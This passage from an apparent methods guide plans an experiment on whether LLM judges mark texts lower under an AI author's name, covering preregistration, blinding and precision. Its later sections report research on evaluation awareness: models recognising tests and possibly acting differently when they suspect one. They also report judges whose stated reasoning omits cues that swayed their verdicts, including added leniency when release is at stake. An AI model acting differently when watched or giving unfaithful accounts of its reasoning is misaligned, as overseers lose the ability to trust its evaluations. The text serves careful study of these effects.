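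### The committed record

The researchers first run a pilot with ten other texts to see how much the marks vary and whether they bunch near the top of the scale. They then lock the plan with a hash and a date recorded by an outside source before drawing the random order.

The plan's two confirmatory comparisons are the tested label against no label and the tested label against the placebo. Any other comparison counts as exploratory. Because running two tests raises the chance of a false positive, Lin recommends a correction such as the Holm procedure, under which the smaller p-value must be below 0.025 and, if it is, the larger must be below 0.05. Lin also asks researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned during development, and the plan can list these.

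The plan should state what result would count as no effect. The researchers might decide that a difference below 0.2 points is too small to matter. They would then claim that a label has no meaningful effect only if the whole confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and not just because the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The plan also needs a rule for odd replies. Some of Sunkavalli's judges gave marks that the scale didn't allow, such as 100 where the choices included 80 and 120. Following a rule fixed in advance, Sunkavalli moved each one to the nearest allowed mark, or to the lower one if it fell halfway, and kept the original replies. The rule here could be to accept "7.5 out of 10" as 7.5, repeat the request once if a reply contains no usable mark, and record the mark as missing if the second reply has none either.

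### Detecting a change of model

Twelve more texts without labels serve as the identity canary. Each judge marks them once before the first round and once after every round, which takes another 4 × 12 × 6 = 288 calls.

These texts can reveal only a large change. If a judge's marks for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between its averages on two occasions has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8²/12), or about 0.33, so a shift of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

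That is tolerable here because every round contains all three conditions, so replacing the model can't create a label effect by itself. But the results would then come from a mixture of two models.

### Hiding the conditions from people

After each mark, the judge writes a two-sentence comment. A program reads the marks, and two people rate a random sample of 360 comments for harshness. Before they start, the program removes the condition label, gives each comment its own random code and replaces any mention of the supposed author with "the author". The raters also guess each comment's condition, which shows whether they can still tell it from the wording.

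Someone else has to read the original comments and count how many mention the label, because anyone who has read the originals knows which comments followed which label.

### Checking whether the judges believe the labels

In separate sessions with no labels or marks, the judges say whether a person or a language model wrote each text. The researchers add some model-written texts to this check, so a judge can't do well by always answering "a person".

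The blinding index, or a direct comparison of the answers for the two kinds of text, shows whether a judge can tell them apart. If it can, it may not believe that Mistral Large 3 wrote any of the 60 texts. A small label effect could then mean either that the judge is fair or that it didn't believe the label.

### How precise the result would be

For each judge and text, the researchers average the five marks under each label and subtract one average from the other. They average these differences over the 60 texts to get one effect per judge, and then average the four judges. The variance of the final figure is:

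variance of the mean label effect = τm²/M + (τt² + 2σ²/S) / (M·I)

M is the number of models, I the number of texts and S the number of sessions per condition. τm is the standard deviation of the true label effect across models, and τt is how much it varies from text to text within a model. σ is session noise, the standard deviation of one judge's marks for the same text under the same label. The 2 is there because each difference is between two noisy averages.

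Suppose τm = 0.3, τt = 0.4 and σ = 0.8. The first term is 0.09/4 = 0.0225. The second is (0.16 + 0.256)/240, or about 0.0017. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.156. With 50 sessions instead of five, the second term falls to about 0.0008, but the first doesn't change, so the standard error only falls to about 0.153.

The first term matters only for claims about models in general, where the researchers treat the four judges as a sample from a larger group. They can leave it out for claims about these four judges alone.

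| Models | Texts | Sessions per condition | Calls | Standard error, models in general | Standard error, these models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 3,600 | 0.156 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 36,000 | 0.153 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 150 | 2 | 3,600 | 0.154 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 60 | 2 | 3,600 | 0.102 | 0.037 |

Ten times as many sessions would reduce the uncertainty about these four judges by a third but barely reduce the uncertainty about the general claim. Testing ten models with two sessions each takes no more calls than the original plan and reduces both uncertainties. Five sessions are still useful if the researchers want to study individual texts, since two marks give little information about any one text.

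Chae and colleagues' blind experiment had the same limit, despite its 9,000 sessions. With ten judges and a τm of 0.41, the first term alone gives a 95% interval of about ±0.25 points around the average, almost as wide as the published ±0.26.

The standard error of 0.156 also makes the four-model study look more precise than it is, because the researchers have to estimate τm from only four judges. A standard way to allow for this is to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives an interval of about half a point either side. That interval is too wide to fit between −0.2 and 0.2, so the study couldn't show that labels have no meaningful effect on models in general, though it could show this for the four judges it tested.

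The formula assumes that each text's peculiarities affect each judge independently. But a text that sounds especially mechanical might make all four judges more willing to believe the Mistral label. Such effects would then average out over only 60 texts, not 240 text-judge pairs. If all the variation between texts were shared by all four judges, the standard error would rise slightly, to about 0.162.

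Similar models are a bigger problem. If the judges' label effects have a correlation of 0.5, four models count as only 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, and the standard error for models in general rises to about 0.24. Two versions of one model may have learned the same bias for or against Mistral from much the same data, so the second would add little. Choosing judges from four companies helps, but their training data still overlap.

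### What to report

The report should give each judge's effect as well as the average of the four, because a school that uses one of the judges needs that judge's effect more than the average. With these figures, the effect for one judge has a standard error of about 0.08.

Zhu and Zhang recommend reporting separately whether the requests ran correctly and whether the measurements were reliable. "All 3,600 calls returned a valid mark" is evidence that the requests ran correctly, but it doesn't show how much a judge's marks vary when it marks the same text again. Zhu and Zhang also recommend publishing the average mark in each condition, the results for the canary texts, the missing marks, every change to the plan, and the original requests and replies.

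The conclusion should name the judges, versions and dates. This study could support a claim such as "These four judges marked practical explanations 0.3 points lower under Mistral's name than under invented names in November 2026", but it tested too few judges, real names and kinds of text (four, one and one) to support "AI judges are biased against AI writing".

### When the judge guesses the purpose

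A study that hides the author can still be recognised as an experiment. People who guess what an experimenter hopes to find may behave accordingly, which is called a demand effect. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists minimising demand effects among the principles of good experiments with people, and uses such principles to assess experiments with models. It also lists avoiding deception, a principle that a study with false labels breaks.

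A judge could plausibly infer the purpose of this study, because its training data may include papers about label bias and an author's name has no obvious use in a request to mark clarity. A judge that infers it is being tested for fairness may ignore the name, so the study would underestimate the effect of names in ordinary use. It may also produce the result the researchers appear to want, which would exaggerate the effect.

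Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking them whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). It reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

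The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so current judges may do even better.

Some of this success may come from the mix of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were longer tasks such as coding. A model that called every chat a test and every longer task real would score about 0.60. Higher scores must also depend on other cues, but these could include features of the chosen tests that a request to mark an essay doesn't share.

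Models also mistake real use for a test. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had six models read real conversations in which different models had written the replies. The six readers answered "test" 53% of the time for replies by GPT models, 60% for Gemini models and 41% for Claude Opus 4.5. A judge that suspects a test in the Mistral study might therefore be just as likely to suspect one when a teacher makes an ordinary request.

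These results show what models can recognise when asked, but not how often a judge thinks about it while marking. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned evaluation in up to a third of runs, while models without written reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

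A model can also distinguish test prompts from real ones without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this in six open-weight models by training a simple classifier on their internal activity. At each model's best layer, the classifier separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. But the classifier may have detected a difference in format or topic, so this doesn't prove that the models recognised the prompts as tests.

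Recognising a test is also easier than guessing its hypothesis. A judge may correctly infer that it is probably being tested, but wrongly infer that the test measures its accuracy rather than its response to the name Mistral.

### What the precautions can and can't do

Putting one version in each session stops the judge from seeing that only the name changes, but the judge still sees the name, which may be enough to make it suspicious.

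A natural prompt makes the name less conspicuous. The submission form presents the name as one detail among several, and the request should look like one a teacher or editor might send, without words such as "experiment" or "bias". During the pilot, the researchers can ask each judge in separate sessions whether several versions of the request look real, and choose the least suspicious one. But any request for a number from 0 to 10 looks somewhat like a benchmark, so a model may still identify it as a possible test, whatever the wording.

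The wording of this pilot question matters. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over a fixed set. If a judge doesn't flag a request as suspicious, the reason may be that the question was wrong for that model.

After the judge has given its mark and comment, the researchers ask it a closing question in the same session, such as "What do you think this request was for?" The question comes too late to affect the mark. People who don't know which condition each answer came from can score the answers with a rubric like the one in *Value Leakage* (2026), which counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and grades confident ones higher. They should record separately whether the judge guessed that the study was about authors' names.

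The differences between conditions are more useful than the totals. If judges mention a study of authorship in 40% of sessions with the Mistral label and 5% without a label, the label is revealing the study's purpose. If they mention a test of some kind in 40% of sessions under every condition, the label probably isn't the reason.

A correct guess about the study's purpose doesn't show that the judge had it in mind while marking, because asking about the purpose prompts the judge to look for one. A wrong guess or no guess is also weak evidence that the judge was unaware of the purpose, since judges often fail to mention things that influence them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and Asgari (2026) gave judges cues about a text's source, its age and its author's education. Even when these cues strongly affected the verdicts, the judges' explanations usually mentioned them rarely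 or never.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found that a judge's reasoning similarly left out the consequences of its verdict. Three judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with or without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. Without the sentence, one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses in one test set as unsafe. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 pieces of reasoning that this judge wrote after reading such a sentence.

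That drop of 9.8 points was the largest of 72 comparisons, so luck may have exaggerated it. In 58 of the 72, the judges became more lenient or didn't change. The experiment had no placebo sentence, so it can't rule out that any extra sentence would have made the judges more lenient. The keyword search could also have missed unusual wording. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a judge's failure to mention something as proof that it didn't affect the judgement.

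Researchers can run extra sessions in which the prompt states that the study measures whether authors' names affect marks. Repeating the tested and placebo labels this way would take 4 × 60 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 more calls. If the difference between the labels hardly changes, guessing the purpose probably had little effect on the main result. If it disappears, guessing the purpose may have reduced the effect in the main result, and ordinary users could see a larger effect than the study found.
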